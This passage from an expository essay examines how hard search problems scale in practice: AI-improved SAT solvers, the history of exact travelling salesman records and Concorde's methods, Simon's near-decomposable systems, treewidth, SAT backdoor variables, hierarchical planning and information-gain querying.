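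Results from the 2026 SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, suggest that extra hardware now adds little to the performance of the best solvers. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that the best solver on a single processor core solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. KIT's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds on 32 cores and 301 with a limit of 200 seconds on 800 cores. If the problems were the same, as KIT's comparison implies, Mallob solved only one more problem with five times as much total computation, although the time limit was also a fifth as long.

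### Solvers that AI systems improved

In 2025 AI systems began to improve entire SAT solvers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave language-model agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, the agents planned a change, rewrote the code and received results from tests run on 800 processors. The three best new solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 problems from the 2025 competition, which the agents had not seen. The winner of that competition solved 334 on the same machines, so the best AI-written solver solved about 4% more. Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, ran this comparison themselves after the competition. Automatic proof checks caught variants that gave wrong answers. The agents did worse without rules written by people.

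Two other systems have results in peer-reviewed journals. AutoSAT, by Yiwen Sun and colleagues, uses language models to rewrite a solver's heuristics. It beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but beat Kissat, one of the best modern solvers, on only 4. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes AutoModSAT, which reorganises a solver into separate modules so a language model can improve them more easily. AutoModSAT outperformed leading solvers on several sets of problems.

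The 2026 SAT Competition provided an outside test of solvers that AI systems wrote or tuned. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists separate categories for them. To win a prize, such a solver had to beat the best one made without AI. According to a promotional article, 凤凰网's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), a team led by the technology company Huawei did so in a category for formulas that have solutions.

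AI systems can also write a separate solver for each family of problems. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an experiment that produced more than 5,700 solvers for about $25,000 in language-model fees, or a little over $4 each. Few human experts would spend weeks on a solver for a single family of formulas, but at that price a specialised solver could be worth writing even for a small family.

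Faster algorithms for easy problems can also lower the base for hard ones. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced a method for multiplying two N × N matrices in about N^2.25 steps, as Root.cz reports in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The previous best exponent was about 2.37. OpenAI has formalized its main claims in Lean. Williams showed in 2004 that matrix multiplication can speed up Max-2-SAT, the task of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible. His method splits the n variables into three groups and multiplies matrices with 2^(n/3) rows. If OpenAI's result is correct, the base for Max-2-SAT falls from about 1.73 to 1.68, which in theory raises the largest solvable n by about 5%. Earlier record-setting methods for matrix multiplication were too slow to use on matrices of any practical size, and Root.cz notes that this one's practical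 value will depend on how well programmers can implement it.

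## The travelling salesman record, 1954 to 2025

The argument from exponential difficulty needs the premise that an agent can solve a hard task only when the instance is small. The travelling salesman problem allows a long test of this premise, because the record of the largest instances solved exactly, with a proof that no tour is shorter, goes back to 1954. The University of Waterloo lists these milestones, among others:

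| Year | Team | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson | 49 |
| 1971 | Held and Karp | 64 |
| 1977 | Grötschel | 120 |
| 1980 | Crowder and Padberg | 318 |
| 1987 | Padberg and Rinaldi | 2,392 |
| 1994 | Applegate, Bixby, Chvátal and Cook | 7,397 |
| 1998 | The same four | 13,509 |
| 2004 | The same four, with Helsgaun | 24,978 |
| 2006 | The same five, with Espinoza and Goycoolea | 85,900 |

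The record grew only 2.4-fold in the first 23 years, then more than 700-fold in the next 29. Computers became faster throughout, so hardware alone is unlikely to explain the change of pace. Problems large enough to have once set records now take about a minute or less to solve. According to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*, a desktop Mac solved a tour of 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds and a tour of 2,141 bars in Daejeon in 67 seconds.

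### Which instance is the largest

The largest solved instance by number of points has 119,614 stars and uses straight-line distances in three dimensions. But according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg119614*, these stars form two separate problems. The star catalogue has no distance for 10,215 of them and puts them all on a sphere 100,000 parsecs from Earth, far beyond the other stars.

The 109,399-star problem is a better single instance, though the team attaches a caveat to that record too. University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* reports that the calculation took only 127.7 days of processor time, whereas finding the shortest route through 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years. The pub problem therefore needed about 700 times as much computing, despite having less than half as many points.

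In July 2026, the University of Waterloo listed a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea as the largest road-map instance solved. William Cook of the University of Waterloo, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University and two colleagues solved it in March 2025. The walk would take 178 days without stops, and the number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998*. The 2006 record is slightly larger, but its 85,900 points come from a chip design at Bell Laboratories rather than a road map.

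The record has grown slowly since 2006 by any of these counts. Even the count of 119,614 stars is only 39% above the 2006 record. The University of Waterloo once speculated that another 30 years of the earlier trend might bring exact solutions to problems with several million cities.

### What faster computers could have added

Brute-force search could not have matched even the 1954 result on far more recent hardware. Cook (2017), in *In pursuit of the traveling salesman*, considers the Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2009, which carried out 1,457 trillion operations per second. If it checked one tour per operation, it would need about 3 trillion years for 33 cities. (Cook gives 28 trillion, but his own figures yield about a tenth of that.)

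A method that takes 2^n steps would have done better, but not by much. If we assume for illustration that computers became ten billion times faster between 1954 and 2006, the speedup would have added 33 cities, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, and raised the record from 49 to 82. The exact figure hardly matters, because even a speedup of a trillion trillion would have raised the record only to about 129. Reaching 85,900 would have taken a speedup of about 10^25,844.

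The researchers also used more computing time for later records, including about 136 processor-years for the 2006 record, but if the computation needed grows as 2^n, extra time helps as little as extra speed. Nearly all of the growth in record size must therefore have come from methods whose computation on these instances grows far more slowly than 2^n.

### Cutting planes

*Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, by Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954, reprinted in 2010), introduced the first such method. Their instance had one city in each of the then 48 states, plus Washington, DC. Their method, now called the cutting-plane method, first replaces the problem with an easier one.

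Each link between two cities receives a value from 0 to 1, including fractions, where 1 means that the tour uses the link and 0 means that it does not. The values of the links at each city must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each city once. Finding the values that give the smallest total length is a linear programming problem, which the simplex method usually solves quickly. Mathematicians call this easier problem a relaxation. Every real tour satisfies its rules, so the smallest total is a lower bound on the length of any tour.

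Suppose there are six cities in two groups of three. Cities in the same group are 1 mile apart, and cities in different groups are 5 miles apart. The shortest solution gives a value of 1 to the three links inside each group, for a total of 6 miles. Every city has two links, but the links form two separate loops instead of a single tour.

A real tour has to leave each group and come back, so the values of the links between the groups must add up to at least 2. This rule is called a subtour inequality. The values of all the links add up to 6, and at least 2 of that must now lie on 5-mile links, so the lower bound rises to 2 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 14 miles. A 14-mile tour is easy to find, and the bound proves that it is the shortest without anyone having to list the 60 possible tours.

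Every way of dividing the cities into two groups gives such a rule, and 49 cities have about 280 trillion divisions. Earlier attempts to use linear programming had stalled because the complete set of rules was far too large. Dantzig and his colleagues avoided this by adding rules only when a solution broke them, then solving the relaxation again each time. Each new rule is called a cutting plane, because it cuts away solutions that are not tours without excluding any tour. Other families of rules remove fractional solutions that satisfy all the subtour inequalities.

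Vašek Chvátal and Cook point out in their introduction to the reprint that the method was not guaranteed to finish. Dantzig and colleagues claimed only that it "sometimes, at least, enables one to find an optimal path and prove it so".

### Branch and bound

When cutting planes leave a gap between the lower bound and the best known tour, the computer splits the set of possible tours in two, for example into those that use a particular link and those that don't. Each half is a subproblem with its own relaxation and cutting planes. The computer discards a subproblem if its lower bound shows that it contains no tour shorter than the best one known, and otherwise splits it again. This procedure, called branch and bound, skips most of the tree of subproblems without missing the best tour, much as alpha-beta pruning does in chess.

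Concorde, a program by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Chvátal and Cook, combines cutting planes with branch and bound. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) still describes it as a state-of-the-art exact solver.

University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* describes one split in the search for the fastest walking tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores. The best known tour took 35,578,434 seconds, and the relaxation showed that no tour could be more than 4,147 seconds shorter. In the relaxation, the links crossing the boundary of one small group of stores added up to 2.8. A tour must cross any such boundary an even number of times, so Concorde split the problem into two cases, one with at most 2 crossings and one with at least 4. After it added cutting planes to each case, the weaker of the two bounds was 1,526 seconds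 below the best known tour, so this one split had removed more than 60% of the gap.

Failed searches also helped later ones. The team ran the search on the Japanese instance several times and kept useful cutting planes from each run. The starting gap fell from 9,137 seconds in the first run to 4,402 in the fifth, which completed the proof.

### A good tour to start from

Branch and bound can discard more subproblems if it starts with a good tour. For the large records, that tour comes from Helsgaun's heuristic program LKH, named after Shen Lin, Brian Kernighan and Helsgaun himself. LKH improves a tour by removing a few links and reconnecting the pieces in a shorter way.

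Helsgaun received the Korean data on 10 December 2024 and replied an hour later with a tour 0.09% longer than the optimum, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The next day he merged 47 LKH tours into one that later turned out to be optimal.

A good tour also lets the computer ignore most links. If the lower bound shows that any tour using a certain link would be longer than the best known tour, the link can't be part of an optimal one. *Local elimination in the traveling salesman problem* (Cook, Helsgaun and colleagues, 2023) adds a second test that uses only the neighbourhood of a link. The computer checks the ways a tour containing the link could pass through nearby cities. If every one allows an exchange that shortens the tour, no optimal tour contains the link.

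The simplest such exchange replaces two crossing links with two that don't cross each other. On a flat map this always shortens the tour, so a shortest tour can't contain both crossing links. With twenty cities, one crossing pair rules out about 7 × 10^14 tours. Cook and colleagues applied both tests to three unsolved instances with at least 100,000 points each. An instance with 100,000 points has about 5 billion possible links, and the tests left fewer than 2.5 per point, or about 250,000 in all.

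### Smaller search trees, 2016 to 2025

Five large road-map instances show how the balance between cutting planes and branching changed. The last column gives the search time per subproblem.

| Instance | Solved | Subproblems | Search, in processor-years | Total, in processor-years | Hours per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 178.7 | 231 | 1.9 |
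| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 200.6 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 90.0 | 97 | 2.0 |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 23.4 | 43 | 1.8 |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 10.2 | 44 | 42 |

The American search ran from March to November on up to 310 processors. For Korea, the team spent more time on each subproblem to keep the tree small. They worked longer on the cutting planes before starting the search and tightened the relaxation repeatedly during it. They also tested 16 ways of making each split before choosing one. The Korean search needed about 1/390 as many subproblems as the American one, but each took about 22 times as long. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish but evaluated each one more carefully.

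The total time fell to about a fifth, though the Korean instance has 65% more stops. Cook and his colleagues caution that they may have been lucky with this instance, since they cannot do enough long runs to compare techniques properly. The total times are also very rough estimates.

Processor-years don't measure the expert judgement that the records also depend on during the search. A user can start Concorde with its default settings on an instance of moderate size and wait, but on the largest instances people watch the gap and decide when to look for more cutting planes, when to branch and which new techniques to try.

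### How Concorde's running time grows

Records involve different instances, computers and settings, so they don't establish how running time depends on the number of cities. Hoos and Stützle measured this directly in *On the Empirical Scaling of Run-time for Finding Optimal Solutions* (2014). They placed cities at random in a square and ran Concorde with default settings on identical machines, solving 1,000 instances at each of eleven sizes from 500 to 1,500 cities. They then fitted three formulas to the median running times and used them to predict the times for instances with up to 4,500 cities.

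| Formula for the median time, in seconds | Prediction for 4,500 cities | Cities gained by doubling computing power from n = 1,000 | From n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.90 × 1.00311^n | 10.5 million seconds | 223 | 223 |
| 0.21 × 1.24194^√n | 431,000 seconds | 213 | 415 |
| 8.83 × 10^−10 × n^3.78 | 58,000 seconds | 201 | 805 |

The median observed time at 4,500 cities was about 344,000 seconds, or four days. The formula with √n came closest by a wide margin, and its prediction was within a factor of 1.6 of the observed time at every larger size. Concorde solved only 65 of the 100 instances at 4,500 cities, but that is enough to determine the median.

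Under the √n formula, doubling the computing power C raises √n by log 2 / log 1.24194, or about 3.2. The largest solvable instance therefore grows from n to

(√n + 3.2)² ≈ n + 6.4√n + 10

and the gain increases with n. A millionfold increase in computing power would raise the limit from 1,000 cities to about 9,100, if the formula holds that far. Under a 2^n cost, it would raise it to 1,020. Even the purely exponential formula in the first row, which fits worse, has a base of 1.003 instead of 2. Each doubling of computing power would then add a fixed number of cities, as the argument about intelligence assumes, but that number would be 223.

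This growth resembles that of the 2^(√n) algorithms for flat maps, but Concorde does not use those algorithms' techniques. Hoos and Stützle knew of no theoretical explanation for Concorde's behaviour and thought one was unlikely for a program with so many heuristic parts.

Their formula greatly overestimates the computing time for the record instances. For the 2001 record, a tour of 15,112 cities, it predicts nearly 2,500 processor-years, but the computation took 22.6. For the 85,900-point record, it predicts more than 10^19 processor-years, but the computation took 136. Hoos and Stützle note that the record runs used other versions and settings of Concorde, and often a different program for the linear programming, so these comparisons are not a fair test of the formula.

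### Instances that remain hard

Solving times also vary widely around the median for instances of the same size. In the random instances, the slowest tenth took at least about 20 times as long as the fastest tenth. Hoos and Stützle also ran Concorde on 54 chip-design instances with 500 to 4,500 points, and it failed to solve 31 of them within seven days of processor time. They believe these instances are hard because many of the links between points have exactly the same length. Researchers had solved far larger instances years before, but for many of these small ones nobody had yet proved which tour was the shortest.

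The list of records therefore includes only solved instances, and instances differ greatly in difficulty. Some well-known challenges remain open. In December 2025 the front page of the University of Waterloo's *Traveling Salesman Problem* site still advertised a $1,000 prize for a 100,000-city instance whose tour draws the Mona Lisa.

In all the records since 1998, the distances come from a map, a chip or the positions of stars. Two places that are both close to a third are therefore close to each other, which helps the computer rule out links and long detours. The record is much weaker evidence about salesman problems with arbitrary distances, where the best worst-case guarantee is still Held and Karp's running time of about n² × 2^n for n cities.

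### Finding a tour and proving it shortest

Much of the computation in an exact solution goes into the proof. An instance with 8,197 cities, also from chip design, is an extreme case. In 2002 LKH found a tour of length 22,339, and the following year another heuristic found one of length 22,338 in under five hours. According to the University of Waterloo's *IDA8197*, Concorde proved in April 2017 that this second tour was optimal, so the shortest route had been available for 14 years before the proof.

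In *On the Empirical Scaling of Running Time for Finding Optimal Solutions to the TSP*, Mu, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues (2017) compared how long Concorde and the heuristics LKH and EAX took to first find an optimal tour on random flat-map instances. They excluded the time Concorde then spent proving the tour optimal. Both heuristics' running times still grew significantly more slowly with the number of cities than Concorde's did.

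Researchers can handle far larger instances if they accept a tour that is proven to be within a small margin of the shortest. According to University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs*, a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. Cook and Helsgaun achieved a tighter guarantee for a tour of 2,079,471 stars, about 25 times as many points as in the Korean tour. Their route is 28,884,352 parsecs long, and a cutting-plane calculation proved that no tour is more than 213.4 parsecs shorter. That is a margin of at most 0.00074%, which University of Waterloo's *gaia2079471* compares to half a city block on a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The search for better tours lasted two years, and the cutting-plane calculation ran for two and a half.

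For most practical purposes, a much less precise answer would do. Helsgaun's first Korean tour, which he sent after an hour, was less than four hours longer than the optimal walk of 178 days. He found an optimal tour the next day. Proving that no shorter tour exists took about 44 processor-years.

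## Splitting a problem into nearly independent parts

On a map, the best route through one district hardly depends on distant cities, so Cook and his colleagues could discard many links by looking only at their surroundings. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems consist of parts that affect one another only weakly. If a solver can find such parts, it can work on them one at a time, and its search time then grows exponentially with the size of a part instead of the size of the whole.

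### The watchmakers and the safe

Simon tells of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and a watchmaker has to put down his work to answer. When Tempus answers, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units. When he answers, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

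Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, which happens about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units of ten parts each per watch, counting the watch itself, but each attempt at a unit has about a 90% chance of success. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

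That is about twice the true figure, because the estimate charges each of Hora's attempts with only five parts' work, although most attempts succeed and use all ten. To complete a unit of s parts, a watchmaker has to add on average

(1/(1 − p)^s − 1) / p

parts, including those he loses. Tempus therefore adds about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of roughly 2,000. The ratio depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about 54% longer than Hora.

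Simon's safe example involves a search, unlike his example of the two watchmakers, who both know which part comes next. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so there are 100^10 combinations, and a thief who tries them blindly needs to test half of them on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when turned to its correct setting, the thief can set one dial at a time and needs about 10 × 50 = 500 tries.

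Suppose instead that the dials click only in groups, when every dial in the group is right:

| Dials per group | Groups | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 |
| 2 | 5 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1 | 5 × 10^19 |

In every row, each dial's correct setting is independent of the others. The thief's work depends on the size of the smallest group of dials he can check separately. If he can only check all the dials at once, their independence doesn't help him.

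### The cost of separate parts

If a problem of size n has b options for each choice and consists of k equal parts that a solver can check separately, the cost falls from b^n to

k × b^(n/k)

With b = 2 and n = 60, blind search has about 1.2 × 10^18 candidates, while six parts of ten choices each have 6 × 2^10 = 6,144 in total. Doubling the computing power lets blind search handle only one more choice. If the problem still has six parts, the same doubling allows six more choices, one in each part. If larger problems instead have more parts of the same size, doubling the computing power doubles the number of choices that can be handled, from 60 to 120.

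The cost returns as the parts become coupled. Suppose that r of the 60 choices affect all six parts. The solver can try every setting of these shared choices and solve the parts separately for each one, at a cost of

b^r × k × b^((n − r)/k)

| Shared choices | Choices left in each part | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6,144 |
| 6 | 9 | 196,608 |
| 12 | 8 | 6.3 million |
| 30 | 5 | 2.1 × 10^11 |

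Each shared choice multiplies the number of candidates the solver must check by about 1.78, so that number grows exponentially with the number of shared choices. When half the choices are shared, the solver still has less than a millionth as many candidates to check as blind search.

### Weak links and few links

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, precisely defined near-decomposability for systems that change over time. Their definition uses a square matrix whose entries give the strength of each variable's influence on every other variable, with the variables ordered so that the strong influences lie in square blocks along the diagonal. The entries outside the blocks are no larger than a bound ε. The system is decomposable into independent subsystems if ε is zero, and nearly decomposable if ε is small but not zero. The theory describes what happens as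 ε approaches zero.

In the short run, each block of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the blocks affect one another only through aggregates, so one variable per block is enough to describe the whole. Simon illustrates this with a building that has thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each, with temperatures of 14 and 18 degrees in one room and 22 and 26 in the other. For each degree of difference, a partition changes the temperature on each side by 1 degree per hour, while the wall between the two middle cubicles changes it by only 0.01. After three hours, the cubicles in each room are within a tenth of a degree of each other, while the rooms still differ by about 7.8 degrees. The rooms take about 300 hours to come within 0.4 degrees of each other, and for nearly all of that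 time one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures.

Treating the blocks separately introduces an error. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the size of this error to the strongest coupling between blocks, ε, and to properties of the blocks themselves, including how strongly the parts within each block are coupled. A small ε alone therefore does not guarantee a given accuracy.

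These results describe how a system behaves rather than how long it takes to find a good design for one. Weak links between parts make a search easier if a nearly best answer will do. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of its parts' scores, plus or minus at most 5 points for interactions between them. A solver that finds the best version of each part and ignores the interactions ends up at most 10 points below the best plan.

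Exact methods need the links between parts to be few, not merely weak. If a rule forbids just one combination of choices in two different parts, solving the parts separately may produce that combination, and the result is then invalid however unimportant the rule seems.

### Subgoals in planning

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. If the plan has n steps and b options at each, blind search costs b^n. Richard Korf in 1987 and Craig Knoblock in 1991 showed that subgoals can reduce this to a cost proportional to n. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, set out the derivation. The planner first solves a simplified problem that leaves out details, and the steps of this outline become subgoals. If the outline has √n steps and each gap takes another √n steps to fill, the total cost is

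(√n + 1) × b^√n

A planner that makes outlines of outlines never has to search more than a fixed number of steps, s, at a time. It carries out (n − 1)/(s − 1) searches of b^s candidates each. For n = 64 and b = 3, blind search covers about 3.4 × 10^30 candidates, and a single outline reduces this to 59,049. With three levels and s = 4, the planner needs 21 searches of 81 candidates each, or 1,701 in all.

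Montgomery and Durfee tested the prediction on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their outline of the solution ignored the smallest disks. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of moves in the solution without subgoals, but only linearly with them. Subgoals don't shorten the solution, though, which takes 2^d − 1 moves for d disks, so each extra disk still doubles the computing time.

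The linear result also assumes that the planner never has to abandon a finished outline. Bacchus and Yang report in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that real problems often violate this assumption. In experiments with two planners, Abstrips and AbTweak, outlines shortened the search only when the planner could complete most of them, and sometimes lengthened it. If an outline has to pass through ten levels of detail and has an even chance of success at each, the planner can complete only about one in a thousand. Gaps can also interact. If j gaps of s steps each affect one another, the planner has to fill them all in a single search of size b^(js), which approaches b^n as more gaps interact.

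The 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube shows how subgoals can interfere. The obvious subgoals are to put the pieces in place one at a time, but every method known to Korf (1985) had to disturb pieces that were already right. His solution was to search in advance for macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that place one more piece and restore any they disturb. A solver that treats each sequence as a single step can then handle the subgoals in order.

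### Treewidth

The formula for shared choices assumes that each of them affects every part. Many links join only two neighbouring parts, and treewidth gives the cost in such cases. Draw a network with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. Then collect the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and connect the bags in a tree so that

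- every variable, and every pair of linked variables, appears together in at least one bag, and
- the bags that contain any given variable form one connected piece of the tree.

The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth of the network is the smallest width of any possible arrangement. A network that is a tree has treewidth 1. If all n variables are linked to one another, they must all share a bag, so the treewidth is n − 1.

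A program works inwards from the ends of the tree. For each bag, it tries every combination of values and records which ones it can extend to the variables further out. This takes about n × b^(w+1) steps, where w is the width. A chain of 1,000 variables with three values each has 999 bags of two variables, so the program tries 999 × 9 = 8,991 combinations instead of 3^1000. As with vertex cover, doubling the computing power lets the program handle either roughly twice the n at the same width or a width larger by only a constant at the same n. Flat maps have a treewidth of at most a constant times √n, so this method can also colour them in subexponential time.

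### Backdoor variables

Other problems become easy once a few variables have values, even though they don't fall into separate parts. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman called such a set of variables a backdoor. The definition assumes a fast procedure that solves some logical formulas and leaves the rest unsolved, such as one that only fills in values forced by those already set. A set of variables is a backdoor if at least one way of setting them lets the procedure find a solution. It is a strong backdoor if, for every setting, the procedure either finds a solution or proves that none exists. A solver that knows a backdoor of B true-or-false variables needs at most 2^B runs of the fast procedure.

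Williams and his colleagues found very small backdoors in several practical formulas. One formula, for a logistics planning problem, had 6,783 variables but a backdoor of only 12, which can be set in 4,096 ways. There are about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, so a solver cannot test every set and relies on heuristics that favour variables with large effects. The size of a backdoor shows how short the search could be if the solver were given the right variables to branch on in advance.

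### Structure in industrial instances

In 2012 Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy measured the modularity of formulas from industry. Modularity is the share of links that fall within groups of variables, minus the share expected if the links were random. Most industrial formulas had high modularity, unlike random formulas. This is plausible, since many industrial formulas describe circuits and programs that engineers built from modules.

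Modularity alone does not explain why solvers do so well on such formulas. Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in 2016 that satisfiability remains NP-hard even for highly modular formulas. Adding thousands of unrelated easy formulas to a small, hard one makes the whole look modular but leaves the hard part as hard as before. The three researchers also showed that clause-learning solvers need exponential time on one class of randomly generated modular formulas.

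Planning offers more direct evidence. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner define a width for planning problems and give a simple blind search whose running time is exponential only in that width. They show that many standard test domains have a small width when the goal is a single fact, such as one package being at its destination, so the search solves them in polynomial time. For goals with several facts, their program uses the same search to order the facts and achieve them one by one. But researchers designed these test domains, so the results are weaker evidence of how often problems outside the laboratory have a small width.

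### How far the world is decomposable

Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are vanishingly rare among all imaginable systems. He thinks they are common in nature because complex forms, like Hora's watches, arise much faster from stable intermediate ones. If every level combines about s units, the time to assemble n elements grows with the number of levels, log n / log s. In such hierarchies, atoms form molecules, cells form tissues, and families form villages. In an economy, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and some overall averages, but household consumption does not fit this pattern because it is strongly linked to most industries.

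Simon raised the main objection himself. Complex systems without this structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", so the world may look decomposable because people notice only what they can take apart. He considered the evolutionary explanation at least half the truth. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers recalls that the idea of hierarchy was later challenged as researchers began to apply complexity theory to organisations.

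The evolutionary explanation covers how systems arise, and the task of changing a system may not divide into the same parts. The body's organs are distinct, for example, but a drug meant for one reaches the others through the blood. The objection also weakens the evidence from past successes, because the problems people have solved were probably easier to divide than problems in general. But Simon attributes the blind spot to the limits of human memory and computation, and a machine has different limits. Searching a part with 40 two-way choices takes about a billion times as many steps as searching one with 10. A computer that checks a billion candidates per second could therefore search the larger part in about the time a person checking one per second would need for the smaller.

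Finding the best way to divide a problem can be as hard as the problems it is meant to simplify, because computing the treewidth of an arbitrary network is NP-hard. But a solver doesn't need the best division. With two-valued variables, a division of width 25 takes 32 times as much computation as one of width 20, which may be feasible, and the answer is still exact.

Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, showed that a program can find useful outlines with little computation. Designers had mostly built them by hand, which he called "largely a black art". His program, Alpine, needed only the statement of a problem and produced a set of outlines in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds of computing time. It looked for conditions that later steps would not disturb. For example, an outline for a robot moving boxes between rooms can ignore the doors, because the robot can open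 them on the way, unless the goal is to close a particular door. Alpine guaranteed that filling in the details would leave the outline's results intact, but not that the details could always be filled in. In tests on several kinds of planning problem, its outlines reduced the search substantially.

### Language models that split long tasks

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues in November 2025, describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system called a language model separately for each move, giving it the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. It repeated the call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

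A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a chance of about 1 in 10^456 of completing the puzzle without an error. If its errors are independent and the system waits until one answer leads by three votes, the error rate falls to about one in a billion per move, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Voting does not correct mistakes the model makes every time. Splitting the task reduced errors but not search, because the prompt already contained a method for solving the puzzle. Like Hora, the system only had to avoid losing its work.

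Splitting can reduce search when a program can check each part. Hilbert, a theorem-proving system that Sumanth Varambally and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to outline a proof as a series of smaller claims. A second model tries to prove each claim in Lean, and the system divides any claim that this model can't prove into smaller ones. Hilbert proved 462 of 660 problems in a collection from the Putnam competition. Once Lean has verified the proof of a claim, the system can keep that claim and search for proofs of the others separately. But a claim in the outline may be false, or too weak to support the theorem, and then the system has to discard the outline and try another, as Bacchus and Yang's planners did.

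## Questions and experiments that shrink the space of hypotheses

When a dial clicks on Simon's faulty safe, the thief can rule out 99% of the remaining combinations. Doctors, engineers and scientists also search by ruling out possibilities. They start with a hypothesis space, the set of explanations that fit the evidence so far, and narrow it with queries, which are questions, tests or experiments. A good query can rule out half of the explanations, even when the hypothesis space is enormous.

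### Twenty questions

Suppose one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,048,576, which is 2^20, and another asks yes-or-no questions. "Is it greater than 524,288?" eliminates half the numbers, whatever the answer. The next question halves the remainder, and after 20 questions only one number is left. No strategy can guarantee success with 19, because 19 answers can come out in only 2^19 ways, so at least two numbers would lead to the same answers. In general, if |H| is the number of hypotheses, finding the right one takes at least

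log₂ |H|

yes-or-no questions in the worst case. A problem with n unknown two-way choices has 2^n hypotheses, but the bound is only n. Doubling the number of questions therefore doubles the n that a questioner can handle, whereas brute-force search has to square its budget to do the same.

A questioner reaches this minimum only if, at every stage, some available question splits the remaining hypotheses about evenly. Someone guessing a password learns only whether each guess is right. A wrong guess eliminates one hypothesis, so finding the right password among 2^20 possibilities takes about 524,000 guesses on average. Cryptographic keys are secure partly for this reason.

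### Expected information gain

Hypotheses are rarely all equally likely, and few questions split them exactly in half. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to compare experiments in such cases, based on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If hypothesis h has probability p(h), the uncertainty in bits is

U = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. For 2^20 equally likely numbers, U is 20 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment is U beforehand minus the average U afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Sandia Labs' *Learning from Experiments* gives an equivalent definition, the average distance by which the results would shift the probabilities.

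If every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, the gain is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), where q is the probability of a yes.

| Probability of a yes | Expected gain, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2^20 (the first guess at a password) | 0.00002 |

Lindley meant the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than to guide a decision. If a doctor would prescribe the same drug for two diseases, a test that tells them apart does not help the doctor choose a treatment, however many bits of information it provides.

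### Thresholds and narrow bands

In active learning, a program learning to classify things chooses which examples to have labelled. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, analysed when this choice saves labels. The best case is a threshold on a line, such as an unknown temperature above which a component fails. If ε is the permitted share of wrong predictions, a learner that tests components at random temperatures needs about 1/ε tests, or 1,000 when ε is 0.001. An active learner can list 1,000 temperatures in order, test the middle one, discard the half whose results it can now predict, and repeat. It finds the threshold after about log₂(1/ε) tests, or about 10 in this example.

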